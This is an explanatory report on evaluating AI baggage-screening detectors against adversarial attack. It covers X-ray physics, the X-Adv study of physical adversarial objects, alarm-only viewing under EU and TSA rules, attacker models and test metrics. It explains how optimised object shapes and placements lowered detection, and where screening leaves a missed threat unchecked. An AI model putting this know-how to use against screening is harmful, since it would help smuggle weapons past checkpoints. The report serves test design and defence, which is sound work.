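# Testing AI security screening against adversarial attack: from digital results to physical evaluation

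## How automated screening works and what an attack on it is

Automated baggage screening uses software to search X-ray or computed tomography (CT) images of bags for prohibited items such as firearms, knives, certain tools and explosives. Airports have long used machines that detect explosives by measuring the properties of a material. Software that recognises a knife or a pistol by its shape is newer and relies on deep neural networks, programs that engineers train on large sets of labelled images instead of writing the rules by hand. The software that marks suspected prohibited items in a scan is called the detector. Its name in European Union law is automated prohibited items detection software, or APID software, while the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of 44 states that runs a common evaluation of security equipment, uses the abbreviation APIDS.

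Small, deliberate changes to an input that would not mislead a person can lead a neural network to a confident wrong answer. For a baggage detector, the worst error is a miss, in which a bag containing a prohibited item goes through without raising an alarm. Whether an attacker could cause misses at a working checkpoint depends on physics and procedure as much as on software, because the attacker controls the bag and not the image file. The consequences of a miss also depend on whether a person looks at the image.

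### From the belt to the image

A passenger puts a bag in a tray and the belt carries it into a tunnel, where a source sends X-rays through it to sensors on the far side. Whatever lies in between weakens the beam. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *X-Adv*, the first study of physical attacks on detectors of this kind, start from the standard law for that weakening:

I = I₀ exp(−μx)

I₀ is the intensity of the beam before it meets an object, I is the intensity after it passes through, and x is the thickness of the object along the beam. The attenuation coefficient μ measures how strongly a material weakens the beam per unit of thickness. It depends on the material's density and atomic composition and on the energy of the X-rays.

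To illustrate the law, suppose an object is 5 centimetres thick and has an invented μ of 0.2 per centimetre. The product μx is 1, and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so 37 per cent of the beam reaches the sensors. At twice the thickness, 14 per cent gets through. Two 5-centimetre slabs of the same material, one behind the other, also let through 14 per cent, because the fractions multiply. A pixel in a flat X-ray image is therefore a total for everything along one line through the bag, so a shoe, a charger and a pair of scissors on the same line merge into one value.

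One reading also cannot separate material from thickness. A slab only 2 centimetres thick with a μ of 0.5 lets through the same 37 per cent. Scanners address this by measuring at two X-ray energies, since μ changes with energy by a different amount in different materials. Suppose that at a lower energy the μ of the thick slab rises from 0.2 to 0.25, and that of the thin slab from 0.5 to 1. The thick slab now passes 29 per cent and the thin one 14 per cent. Dividing the logarithm of the lower-energy reading by that of the higher-energy reading cancels out the thickness. The resulting ratio, 1.25 for the thick slab and 2 for the thin one, is a clue to composition.

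The scanner's software converts this ratio into colour. In the scheme that Liu and colleagues describe, organic substances such as plastics and clothing appear orange, inorganic ones such as metals blue, and mixtures green. These false colours represent material and are unrelated to an object's visible colour, so a red plastic comb and a white one look the same in the scan. Where objects of different materials overlap, the ratio reflects the mixture along the X-ray's path, and the colour can mislead.

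CT deals with much of the overlap. The scanner takes readings from many angles around the bag, and a computer calculates the three-dimensional arrangement of material that would account for them all. The result is a volume of small cells, called voxels, each with its own estimated attenuation. Objects that cover one another in a flat image can be separated in this volume. This helps screeners, who can check a bag in 3D and turn it through 360 degrees, according to an official at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Liu and colleagues attacked detectors that work on flat false-colour images, whereas every scanner on ECAC's current list of approved APID configurations is a CT machine. A failure on a flat image is a reason to test a CT system, but it does not show how well that system would perform.

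### From the image to the search table

The detector takes the image and returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a label such as "knife" and a confidence score. Training adjusts the network so that, over many example images, its labels and positions match those supplied by human annotators as closely as possible. In operation, the system raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the probability of detection (the share of bags with a prohibited item on which the system alarms) and the false alarm rate (the share of harmless bags on which it alarms), so any setting is a compromise. An attack on the detector can succeed by pushing a score from just above the threshold to just below it.

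A modern scanner runs more than one kind of algorithm. In a&s Adria's *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*, the manufacturer Smiths Detection says its deep-learning models search for the shapes, textures and visual patterns of prohibited items, while more classical algorithms use density and effective atomic number to find explosives and similar substances. The published attacks on baggage detectors target the deep-learning models. An object that caused errors in those models would not necessarily cause errors in the explosives algorithms, which rely on other features of the scan.

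EU rules also treat the two kinds of alarm differently. In the consolidated rules as of September 2024, the European Commission (2024) requires screeners to resolve every APID alarm to their own satisfaction, so that they are reasonably sure nothing prohibited gets through. The rules do not prescribe a method, so a screener may be able to resolve the alarm from the image or may open the bag. An alarm from explosive detection systems (EDS) equipment, which scans for explosives, normally requires further screening by an additional method, with an exception for some older machines that work without APID software. If doubt remains about a cabin bag, the screener must reject it or screen it again.

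When screening works as intended on a bag with a knife in it, the scanner builds the volume, the detector puts a box around the blade with a high score, and the lane diverts the tray. The screener looks at the marked image and sends the bag to the search table, where a colleague carries out a hand search, a manual check of the bag and its contents. Every step after detection depends on the detector drawing that box. If it doesn't draw one, what happens next depends on procedure.

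### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer, although a person would notice little or nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues define it by two conditions. The detector's output for the altered image must differ from the correct labels and boxes, and the distance between the altered image and the original must stay below a small limit, ε. The second condition matters because anyone can make a detector fail by painting the whole image black. Adversarial examples are surprising because they need so little change. An attacker who knows the model can calculate which direction of change in each pixel increases the model's error, then move every pixel slightly in its calculated direction.

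That procedure is a digital attack, a test that alters an image file without putting anything through a scanner. To carry it out at a checkpoint, an attacker would need access to the data between the sensors and the detector. A passenger with a suitcase cannot get that access, but someone who broke into the network perhaps could. A paper published by the Council of the European Union reports that a Commission risk assessment of detection equipment at airports, ports and borders found major vulnerabilities linked to remote maintenance. But an intruder with that much access could use simpler methods, such as suppressing the alarm, and would hardly need to calculate precise changes to an image. Network intrusion is a serious risk that calls for a different kind of test.

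A physical attack uses a real object that goes through the scanner with the bag. Liu and colleagues describe a bag as a list of items and the scanner as a process that turns the list into an image. The attacker may add an item to the list but cannot control what happens afterwards. Attenuation, overlap with the other contents, how the bag lies in the tray and the scanner's own image processing all affect how the object appears in the image the detector receives. The pixel limit ε no longer applies directly, since even a small object changes some pixels a great deal. Liu and colleagues replace it with two practical limits, that the added object should be small and that it should not cover the prohibited item.

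The rule against covering the item separates these attacks from ordinary concealment. If a smuggler encloses an item in dense metal, neither a detector nor a person can find it in the image, though a person would see a suspicious opaque block. Liu and colleagues exclude this case because the metal hides the item's identifying features and inspectors would easily notice it. They also exclude an earlier attack by Mowery and colleagues on a full-body X-ray scanner, which did not target a neural network. An evaluator can ask whether a competent screener, given the same image, would still find the item. If the screener would find it and the detector does not, the fault is in the detector, but if the screener could not find it either, the problem is what the scanner can record.

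The European Commission's rules include countermeasures against concealment. Staff must take out of a cabin bag any item dense enough to impair the screener's ability to analyse the contents, then screen the bag and item separately. EDS equipment must also alarm when it detects something that prevents it from detecting explosives. The public rules for APID software contain no such clause. They require only that the software detect prohibited items and indicate them by an alarm, and leave the detailed requirements to a separate decision. An assessor with access to that decision should check what it requires for bags that the software cannot properly analyse, because the rule on dense items assumes that a human screener is examining the bag.

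Clutter in a tightly packed bag can lower a detector's performance even when no one is trying to attack the system or conceal anything. If a detector misses a threat in a bag that holds an adversarial object, the miss alone does not prove that the object's design mattered, because any object of that size might have had the same effect.

### Why printed patterns do not carry over

Much of what the public knows about physical attacks comes from research on camera-based systems. Researchers have printed patches that make an image classifier give the wrong label, and altered traffic signs to make recognition software misclassify them. These attacks work because a camera records reflected light, and ink changes the light a surface reflects.

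X-rays mostly pass through the surface. Liu and colleagues put their wavelengths at 0.001 to 10 nanometres, against 390 to 780 for visible light, and conclude that attacks on colour and texture will have no effect. The attenuation law shows why. If a layer of ink has the same invented μ as before, 0.2 per centimetre, and a generous thickness of 0.001 centimetres, then μx is 0.0002 and the ink removes 0.02 per cent of the beam. That is negligible compared with everything else in a suitcase, and a different shade of ink would make no difference. The image records what an object is made of and how thick it is along each line, and hence its outline, so a pattern that exists only as colour does not appear.

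The law also limits which digital attacks can be carried out physically. A digital attack can lighten or darken any pixel, but an object added to a bag can only reduce the beam's intensity, because exp(−μx) is never greater than 1. Many altered images that defeat a detector on a computer therefore could not be produced by any set of objects that someone could pack, so a result from image files may not hold for real bags. Liu and colleagues instead worked with the shape of a solid object, because shape survives the scan. Since printed patterns fail under X-ray, evaluators can learn very little from camera evidence about whether detectors are safe, and the attacks worth testing involve real objects.

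### Why a miss now counts for more

For most of the history of X-ray screening, a person looked at every image, and detection software helped by drawing attention to possible threats. In 2023, Liu and colleagues showed that their adversarial objects degraded detection on images from a real scanner. They wrote in their ethics statement that an attacker would still find it difficult to get a prohibited item through, because human inspectors also check the luggage. They advised the airport checkpoint they had contacted to pay attention to its employment of inspectors.

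In the same year, EU law began to allow software to analyse some images in place of a screener. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023), which has applied since 1 April 2023, rewrote point 4.1.2.5 of the EU's detailed aviation security rules. Where an airport uses conventional X-ray equipment, a screener must still view each image. Where it uses EDS equipment, each image must be "viewed by the screener or analysed by automated prohibited items detection (APID) software". The rules accept APID software only in combination with EDS equipment, so a bag that no person looks at still passes through an explosives algorithm. Two later amendments, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) and its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026), left the point unchanged.

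This permits alarm-only viewing, in which a screener sees a bag's image only if the software has alarmed. Vendors call it "image on alarm only". The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, describes the same shift in general terms. According to its *Toolkit on Human Factors and Technology*, many screening machines leave the final decision to the screener, while EDS and APIDS can also run fully automatically. Alarm-only viewing is attractive because most bags contain nothing of interest, and reading images is tiring enough that EU rules normally limit a screener to 20 minutes of continuous viewing, followed by at least 10 minutes without images.

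Under alarm-only viewing, no screener checks the bags the detector wrongly clears. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a detector misses 10 of every 100 bags that contain a weapon, and that a screener who views every image finds 8 of those 10. Two bags then get through, compared with all 10 under alarm-only viewing. If an attack raises the detector's misses to 50 and the screener still finds four in five of them, 10 bags get through when the screener views every image and 50 under alarm-only viewing. The attack therefore lets through 40 more bags under alarm-only viewing, five times the increase of 8 when a screener views every image.

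This arithmetic assumes that the screener finds four in five of the weapons the software misses, whatever the reason for the miss. Clutter that hides a weapon from the software may well hide it from the screener too, in which case human review would catch fewer weapons than the example suggests. An adversarial object designed to exploit the weaknesses of a network might not fool a person, and human review would then catch more. Screeners may also come to rely on the software. ECAC (2026) reported in its February newsletter that its training experts had considered research into possible side effects of errors in the automated alarms meant to help screeners.

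### Where alarm-only viewing stood in 2026

ECAC (2026) publishes a list of APID configurations that have been through its common evaluation. Each entry covers one configuration, meaning an exact combination of scanner, software version, trays and operating procedure. The 28 July 2026 edition lists two developers. SeeTrue, a software company, is listed with a date of 7 January for a product that runs on the Analogic ConneCT and Rapiscan 920CT scanners. Smiths Detection is listed with a first date of 10 April for software on its own HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX. Both products meet Standard 1, one of three standards in the EU rules.

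The list identifies the operating procedures only by title or document number, so the public information on alarm-only viewing comes from the companies and the trade press. SeeTrue (2026) stated in January that its approval enables the practice and that airports already using it, which it did not name, had seen immediate gains in throughput. Passenger Terminal Today, a trade magazine, reported in April that the approval of the Smiths Detection product covers alarm-only workflows. In its announcement, Airport Suppliers' *Smiths Detection Secures ECAC Certification for AI‑Driven Cabin Baggage Screening*, the company promises "true alarm-only viewing" in which operators skip routine image review. National approvals came earlier. Passenger Terminal Today's *Netherlands approves Smiths Detection's automated detection algorithm* reported that the Dutch security authority accepted the algorithm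 in October 2024 after tests by the research organisation TNO. SeeTrue dates its own Dutch certification to April 2025.

The largest installation with published figures is at Frankfurt Airport. In *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security*, the airport's operator, Fraport, announced regular use of APIDS on more than 50 CT scanners across all terminals. Passenger Terminal Today's *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints* dates the announcement to 22 January 2026. Fraport says that the software helps staff evaluate images and that staff make the final decisions on how to deal with the items it detects. This is reassuring about false alarms, but it leaves open whether anyone views the image of a bag in which the software has detected nothing.

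In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs most checkpoints and sets its own standards. SeeTrue (2026) announced in July that its software had received TSA certification for use with the ConneCT scanner. It said it had first installed the software in lanes for pre-vetted passengers at Indianapolis, around the Indianapolis 500 motor race, and then at other airports serving football World Cup host cities. The software shows its results on the scanner's operator interface, and SeeTrue did not describe those lanes as alarm-only. In June, however, SeeTrue (2026) had announced that the TSA and a Department of Homeland Security laboratory used its alarm-only system in a field assessment at the Nashville checkpoint, after an earlier demonstration in Las Vegas.

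Smiths Detection followed in August with a TSA certification, Level 2AB, for software that flags bags needing an operator's attention. Passenger Terminal Today says the certification is for prohibited item detection software but describes Level 2AB as an explosives standard, so the article is poor evidence of how well the product finds knives or guns.

Whether human inspectors still provide the protection that Liu and colleagues counted on in 2023 therefore depends on the lane.

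| Way of working | Who views a bag that raised no alarm? |
|---|---|
| Conventional X-ray | A screener, for every image |
| EDS equipment without APID software | A screener, for every image |
| EDS equipment with APID software as an aid | A screener, for every image, with the software's marks |
| EDS equipment with APID software, alarm-only viewing | Nobody |

The first three rows describe a large but unknown share of the world's checkpoints. The 2023 argument holds for these checkpoints, though it depends on how well people perform when software is helping them. In the last row, the argument fails for bags in which the software misses a threat. A screener may still find the threat if a harmless object in the same bag sets off an alarm and the screener looks at the image, but this becomes less likely as false alarms are reduced.

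General assurances of human oversight do not address attacks that prevent an alarm. ICAO's *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2026), a working paper that the United States presented to a regional aviation meeting, states that the TSA's prohibited-item algorithm lets officers concentrate on alarmed bags, while people stay in charge of complex or ambiguous situations. A successful attack creates no such situation, because the bag raises no alarm and, under alarm-only viewing, no officer has reason to examine it. ECAC's technical experts have been tasked this year with a concept paper on threat image projection for APIDS and alarm-only viewing. Threat image projection inserts fictitious threats into the image stream to check whether screeners notice them, so it needs rethinking where screeners never see most of the images.

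## Defining the system, the attacker and the failure to be tested

Two tests of the same software can support very different conclusions, because the consequences of a miss depend on who looks at the bag afterwards. Before scanning anything, an assessor has to define the system under test, the kind of attacker the test imitates and the errors that count as failures.

### A model, a configuration or a checkpoint

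The smallest unit to test is the model, meaning the trained network on its own. Liu and colleagues tested only models, even in their physical experiments. They put 3D-printed objects through a commercial scanner, but its manufacturer's detection software was a business secret, so they fed the scans to research detectors that they had trained themselves. Only the scanner was commercial, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about the manufacturer's software, although they write in their introduction that they "successfully attack a commercial X-ray security inspection system".

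A configuration includes more than the detection algorithm. In ECAC's July list, one entry covers two variants of a scanner, two versions of the algorithm, six trays identified by part number and one operating procedure. The list is based on a laboratory evaluation programme, and according to ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment*, the findings are valid only for the configurations listed. Each country's aviation security authority still decides whether to approve the equipment. In May, ECAC's management group accepted a change to the same entry on the ground that it did not affect detection. Anyone assessing attacks needs to re-examine such changes, because an update that does not affect ordinary detection may still change how the network responds to an adversarial object.

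In the EU, a configuration also includes an explosives algorithm, which the European Commission (2023) requires alongside APID software for both passengers' bags and non-passengers' belongings. If the APID software misses a knife, the bag may still trigger an alarm because the explosives algorithm has reacted to something harmless. The test team should decide in advance whether such a bag counts as caught, and should record the two kinds of alarm separately.

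People and procedures at a checkpoint also affect the outcome. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), professional screeners examined X-ray images with marks from a simulated explosives detection system. The system marked 75 per cent of the bombs. The screeners, who looked at every image, found 90 to 93 per cent, depending on the experimental condition. If they accepted every correct mark, they must have found 60 to 72 per cent of the bombs that the system missed; if they rejected some, they found more. Under alarm-only viewing, they would have found at most 75 per cent of all the bombs. No attack caused the system's misses, so the results give only a rough idea of how well people would catch misses that an attacker causes.

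Official testing in the United States keeps these levels separate. *Aviation Security* (2019), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, describes the test sequence for new screening technology. A government laboratory checks whether the machine meets the detection requirements, a second facility tests qualities such as reliability and maintainability, and the TSA then tries units at selected airports. Testers could add an attack test at any of these stages. At an airport, it would show whether a bag gets through, but unless the team also logged the software's output, they could not tell whether the detector or the screener had failed.

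For most attack assessments, the best place to start is the scanner and its detection algorithm together. This configuration includes the real hardware and software, and its output is easy to record. A Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) report describes a certified explosives detection system as a scanning device plus an algorithm that returns either alarm or no alarm for each bag.

### What the attacker knows and how often they can try

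The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. A passenger who packs an adversarial object is attempting evasion, changing the input to a finished model so that its output is wrong. Poisoning happens earlier, when someone tampers with the training data or the model itself. It can leave a backdoor, a fault that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. Test bags are unlikely to contain that pattern by chance, so checking for poisoning calls for an audit of the developer and its suppliers.

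A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, which NIST takes to include the training data, the model's design and any defences. Hardly any passenger has such knowledge, but a dishonest employee of the developer might, and so might someone who had stolen the model's files. According to NIST, researchers study white-box attacks to find out how a system performs in the worst case. The developer is well placed to run such a test, and Liu and colleagues advised the companies they had contacted to try the researchers' method on their own detectors. If the attack succeeds, the developer has found a weakness but has not shown that a traveller could exploit it. If it fails, the attack may simply have been too weak. NIST notes that stronger attacks have often broken published defences that researchers had tested against weak attackers.

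In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares an object using a surrogate model and hopes that it also works on the real detector. This needs no access to the target, and public datasets and published detectors make surrogates easy to obtain. It is therefore the most plausible of the technically sophisticated attacks at a checkpoint, though far from certain to work. When Liu and colleagues moved their attacks between models on image files, each attack was weaker on every other model they tried than on the one it was made for. A surrogate trained on flat images is also a poor substitute for a detector that works on CT volumes. NIST uses the term gray-box for knowledge between the white-box and black-box cases, such as knowing the network's general design or having data similar to its training data. An attacker with a collection of images from the same type of scanner would have gray-box knowledge.

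The attacker may also learn from repeated attempts. NIST distinguishes attackers who see a model's confidence scores from those who see only its final decision, and reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That number is modest for an online service but infeasible for a passenger at a checkpoint, who must send a bag through the scanner for each query. The passenger also learns only whether the lane diverts the tray, which may happen for reasons unrelated to the detector. Repetition is much more realistic for someone with private access to the same scanner and software, or for an employee who is screened every working day. A test plan should therefore state how many attempts the assumed attacker gets and what they learn from each.

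Repeated attempts can improve an attacker's chance of success even if the attacker learns nothing from them. If the probability of detection is 90 per cent and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. The chance that all five go undetected is 1 in 100,000. The relevant figure depends on whether a single alarm would stop further attempts.

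Real attackers may not use any of the research methods. NIST describes a commercial phishing page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, whose creators had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring without calculating the best change. The comparison is limited because phishing pages are cheaper to produce than suitcases, but it is still a good reason to include some unsophisticated attempts in a test as well as objects designed by an algorithm.

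### Which errors count as failures

In most of their attacks, Liu and colleagues tried to make the detector assign any wrong label, so mistaking a folding knife for a utility knife counted as a success. That mistake would matter little at a checkpoint, because both knives are prohibited and the system would alarm either way. It would matter if the wrong label belonged to a category that does not trigger an alarm. An assessor therefore needs to know which labels trigger an alarm before deciding that a confusion is harmless.

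Security standards use a simpler account of error. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that the decision on a bag has four possible outcomes, because the bag either contains a prohibited item or does not, and the decision is either right or wrong. The probability of detection summarizes the outcomes for bags that contain a prohibited item, and the false alarm rate summarizes the outcomes for harmless bags.

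GAO reports that US detection standards, which are classified, set a minimum probability of detection and a maximum probability of false alarm. The standards need both limits because a detector that alarmed on every bag would have a perfect probability of detection.

A detection model can have a higher probability of detection than human inspectors and also a higher false alarm rate. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* compares the decisions of inspectors and a detection model on 33,819 images, using an expert's second judgement as the reference. Of the 8,627 images that should have been rejected, the model wrongly cleared 339 and the inspectors 840, so the probability of detection was 96 per cent for the model and 90 per cent for the inspectors. But the model also rejected 4,952 of the 25,192 harmless images, a false alarm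 rate of 20 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the inspectors.

The same table contains no image that both the inspector and the model wrongly cleared. There may have been none among the 19,495 images that both cleared, but an item they both missed would appear in the figures only if the expert spotted it. A test team that packs its own bags avoids this problem because it knows what is in them.

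False alarms also do harm. If a lane handles 300 harmless bags an hour, a rise in the false alarm rate from 5 to 20 per cent means 45 more bags an hour need a closer look or a hand search. In an account of CT-based explosives systems, the US National Academies list two further risks: false alarms divert staff from other threats, and screeners come to expect harmless bags. Huegli and colleagues cite research on the "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have seen many false alarms start to ignore alarms. If managers respond to frequent false alarms by raising the detector's threshold, the probability of detection falls.

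An attacker could want to cause this disruption. NIST distinguishes attacks on integrity, which make a system give wrong answers that suit the attacker, from attacks on availability, which stop others from using it properly. A knife that passes through unmarked is an integrity failure. A lane that is held up by false alarms has lost availability, although the availability attacks NIST lists work by corrupting or overloading the model, rather than by placing objects in bags. An assessor should measure the two kinds of failure separately, because an object that causes one may not cause the other.

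### Why mAP can mislead

Research papers on baggage detectors mostly report mAP, a score for boxes and labels. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, a box counted as correct if it had the right label and overlapped the annotators' box by at least 50 per cent. For each category of item, researchers rank the detector's boxes from most to least confident and work down the list. At each step they calculate precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of real items found so far. The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision for that category, and mAP is the mean over all categories, on a scale from 0 to 100.

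In an invented test of 20 bags, five contain a knife, five contain a pair of scissors and ten are harmless. The system raises an alarm for any detection box with a confidence of 0.5 or more. Without an attack, it correctly marks all the knives and scissors at 0.9 and marks nothing else.

| What the detector does | mAP | Probability of detection | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks every item correctly | 100 | 100% | 0% |
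| Labels all five knives as scissors | 50 | 100% | 0% |
| Draws no box on two knives and two pairs of scissors | 60 | 60% | 0% |
| Marks every item correctly, and draws a false box in eight harmless bags | 100 | 100% | 80% |

If the detector labels every knife as scissors, the average precision for knives is 0. The average precision for scissors stays at 1, provided that the mistaken boxes have lower confidence (0.8, for example) than the correct ones. The mean average precision (mAP) is then 50%, the worst score in the table, yet every bag containing a knife or scissors still triggers an alarm. If the detector instead draws no box around four of the items, its remaining boxes are all correct but recall reaches only three out of five in each category. The mAP is higher, at 60%, but four bags containing a weapon go through.

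The last row shows a different problem that mAP does not measure. If the false boxes have a confidence of 0.6, they rank below all the correct ones. The detector has already found every item by that point in the list, so the false boxes don't reduce the area under the curve. The mAP is perfect even though eight out of ten harmless bags go to the search table.

Liu and colleagues found a real case of the same reversal in their digital tests. They attacked DOAM, a research detector designed for X-ray images, using a public image set of knives and scissors. Without an attack, its mAP was 74.02. They then ran two versions of their attack, one meant to cause any wrong label and one meant to make the detector treat prohibited items as background.

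| Aim of the attack | mAP under attack | Missed boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 23.05 | 1,274 |
| Hiding the item | 38.82 | 1,632 |

The attack aimed at any wrong label reduced mAP far more, but the attack aimed at hiding items caused 358 more missed boxes, an increase of 28 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute this discrepancy mainly to false boxes. The first attack made the detector draw many of them with high confidence, which lowered precision and therefore mAP. The second produced fewer, so precision fell less even though the detector missed more items. They concede that the hiding attack may be more meaningful for security inspection, but mAP remains their main measure, and most of their published results describe attacks aimed at any wrong label. Those results probably overstate some dangers and understate others, and readers cannot tell which from mAP alone.

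### From missed boxes to missed bags

Counting missed boxes comes closer to measuring what matters at a checkpoint, but the number of missed boxes can differ from the number of missed bags. Liu and colleagues used a confidence threshold of 0.8, so they would have counted a correct box at 0.7 as missed, although a scanner with a threshold of 0.5 would have alarmed on it. A bag may also contain two prohibited items, and a detector that overlooks the knife but marks the scissors has missed one box and no bags. Even a false box on a harmless charger can cause a bag with an unmarked knife to be searched.

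These differences can all make missed bags fewer than missed boxes. A missed bag has no box above the alarm threshold, so every prohibited item in it is also a missed box. At the same threshold, there can therefore never be more missed bags than missed boxes, and there may be far fewer. The gap between the two attacks on DOAM could well be wider in bags than in boxes, because the attack aimed at any wrong label left more confident false boxes, each of which could have set off an alarm. The published totals are not enough to work out the number of missed bags.

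Boxes also don't correspond one-to-one with objects. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, filmed a single vase for 500 frames under one set of conditions and obtained 955 detections, because the detector kept marking the upper and lower parts separately. A test that counts bags instead of boxes avoids this problem.

Even when a bag alarms, the screener may still miss the threat if the alarm points to the wrong place. Huegli and colleagues tested this with a final sample of 99 screeners. Some saw false explosives alarms only on harmless bags, while others saw some or all of them on bags that held a gun or a knife elsewhere in the image. Detection of knives was about 8 per cent worse when alarms pointed to the wrong place, and the differences for guns were smaller. The researchers recommend sending every bag with an explosives alarm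 to a secondary search instead of letting the screener resolve the alarm on screen. Their alarms came from a simulated explosives system, so the size of the effect for APID alarms is uncertain. An assessor can account for the effect by recording where the alarm box was as well as whether the bag alarmed. If screeners at the lane may clear an alarm from the image, the results should report misplaced boxes separately.

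Finally, a failure only counts against an attack if it would not have happened anyway. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero tested three printed adversarial patches and a plain square of white paper, each placed between a camera and the vase, at several distances and under two kinds of light. For each patch they calculated a score:

S = average over all conditions of (f₀ − f₁) ÷ n

Here f₀ is the number of frames in which the detector found the vase without a patch, f₁ is the number with the patch and n is the number of frames filmed. The best adversarial patch scored 0.536 and the weakest 0.135. White paper scored 0.241, so it hid the vase better than one of the adversarial patches. In one close-up condition, the detector missed the vase in all 500 frames without a patch and found it in all 500 with the white paper. Without white paper as a comparison, a tester would have misjudged how much the adversarial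 patches contributed.

The same subtraction works for bags. Suppose the probability of detection is 95 per cent with no added object, 88 per cent with a control object and 70 per cent with an adversarial one. The adversarial object lowers detection by 25 percentage points. If the test has enough scans to distinguish the three rates, 7 of those points can be attributed to ordinary clutter and 18 to the object's design. A security decision should rest on the 70 per cent, because a smuggler benefits from the whole drop. The developer can use the 18 points to judge how much of the problem is specific to the attack.

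### Writing the claim

A claim about a test should fix all of these choices before the first scan, including the alarm threshold, since anyone could improve the probability of detection afterwards by lowering it. With invented details and pass marks, it might read:

> The laboratory will test scanner model A with software version 4.2, tray type B and the alarm-only procedure of 1 March, at the alarm threshold used in service. The attacker prepares objects using public research models and gets no trial runs. A failure occurs when a bag containing a knife from the agreed list raises no APID alarm. The configuration passes if its probability of detection with the attack objects is at least 85 per cent and no more than 5 percentage points below the figure with control objects, and its false alarm rate on harmless bags is at most 5 per cent.

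## What tests on image files show and where they stop

Most published tests of baggage detectors under attack are digital, so an assessor who has written a claim about a configuration will probably find several digital results and few others. Their usefulness depends on how much of the physical process the researchers modelled.

### Three ways to test in software

The simplest method is to change the pixels of a stored scan freely, up to the limit ε. This needs only the model, some labelled images and a graphics card. It can measure how sensitive a network is to details that a person would ignore, so it is useful for comparing versions. For example, a developer might find that one release of a detector fails when each pixel changes by 2 brightness levels out of 255, while the next does not fail until the change reaches 8.

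The method assumes that an attacker can alter the image file, so a detector that passes may still be vulnerable to adversarial objects. Liu and colleagues trained one detector to resist faint pixel changes spread across an image and found that this gave it only limited protection against their adversarial objects. They attributed this to the difference between such changes and a compact object in one part of the image.

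A more realistic test inserts a simulated object into a real scan. Threat image projection does something similar when it shows screeners fictitious weapons. The tester needs a model of how the scanner would draw the object, and Liu and colleagues built theirs on the attenuation law:

c = a exp(−bd) + q

Here c is a colour value in the image and d is the object's thickness along the beam. The constants a, b and q depend on the material. To find them, the researchers scanned samples of known thickness on a commercial machine and fitted the curve to the resulting colours. In the fit they report, the curve accounted for more than 98 per cent of the variation in two of the three colour components, and the third did not vary. The software then multiplies the object's image into the stored scan, pixel by pixel. Because every step uses a smooth formula, a computer can calculate how a small change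 in the object's shape would alter the detector's error, and use that to improve the shape gradually.

Liu and colleagues needed only about 68 seconds to compute ten images on one graphics card. The calibration scans take more work, and someone has to repeat them for each machine. An insertion test can show that a shape someone could make would mislead the detector among realistic contents. This result depends on the colour curve still holding where objects overlap, the object staying exactly where the software put it, and the rest of the bag looking the same with the object inside. In a full suitcase, other things would have to move to make room.

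Full simulation also models the scene and the sensor. For baggage, that would mean packing a virtual bag, tracing X-rays through everything in it, adding sensor noise and then imitating the scanner's own image processing. This takes the most work to set up, but each further image takes almost none, and the tester can change one condition while holding the others constant. However, the tester has to trust every part of the model. The most developed examples come from research on road traffic.

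### The 2023 experiment on image files

The 2023 X-Adv study is the best-known insertion test on baggage scans. Liu and colleagues trained four detectors on each of two public datasets. OPIXray has 7,109 training images and 1,776 test images showing five kinds of knives and scissors. HiXray, which comes from airport scanners, has 36,295 training images and 9,069 test images showing eight categories of items, such as laptops, batteries and liquids. Two of the detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, are general-purpose designs, while DOAM and LIM add components meant for X-ray images.

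They also inserted a control object, which was the plain starting shape before the software had optimised anything. These are the mAP scores on OPIXray when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector:

| Detector | No added object | Control object | Adversarial object |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 72.23 | 61.46 | 19.20 |
| Faster R-CNN | 64.92 | 53.05 | 23.33 |
| DOAM | 74.02 | 67.79 | 23.05 |
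| LIM | 73.07 | 66.44 | 22.46 |

The control object lowered DOAM's score by about 6 points, and the adversarial object lowered it by about 51. This rules out the possibility that any small extra object would have made the detector collapse. Poor training is also an unlikely explanation, since a badly trained detector should have done badly with the control too. Plain clutter can explain about 12 per cent of the drop for DOAM, but 29 per cent for Faster R-CNN. In one category of knife, the control alone cut SSD's score by more than half.

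The software optimised the adversarial object's shape and searched for a damaging position. The control had neither advantage, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the damage came from shape and how much from position. In a further test on DOAM, the researchers kept the optimised shapes but chose positions near the item at random, and mAP fell only to 38.11. They don't report a test with a plain object in the searched positions, which would have separated the two effects. Anyone repeating the experiment should put the control exactly where the adversarial object goes.

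Another of their comparisons shows roughly how much an attack weakens when it has to be a solid object. A flat pattern of thicknesses that no one could manufacture lowered DOAM's score to 42.04, while a buildable shape in comparable fixed positions lowered it only to 51.64. The attack lost about 30 per cent of its effect, even before any test in a scanner.

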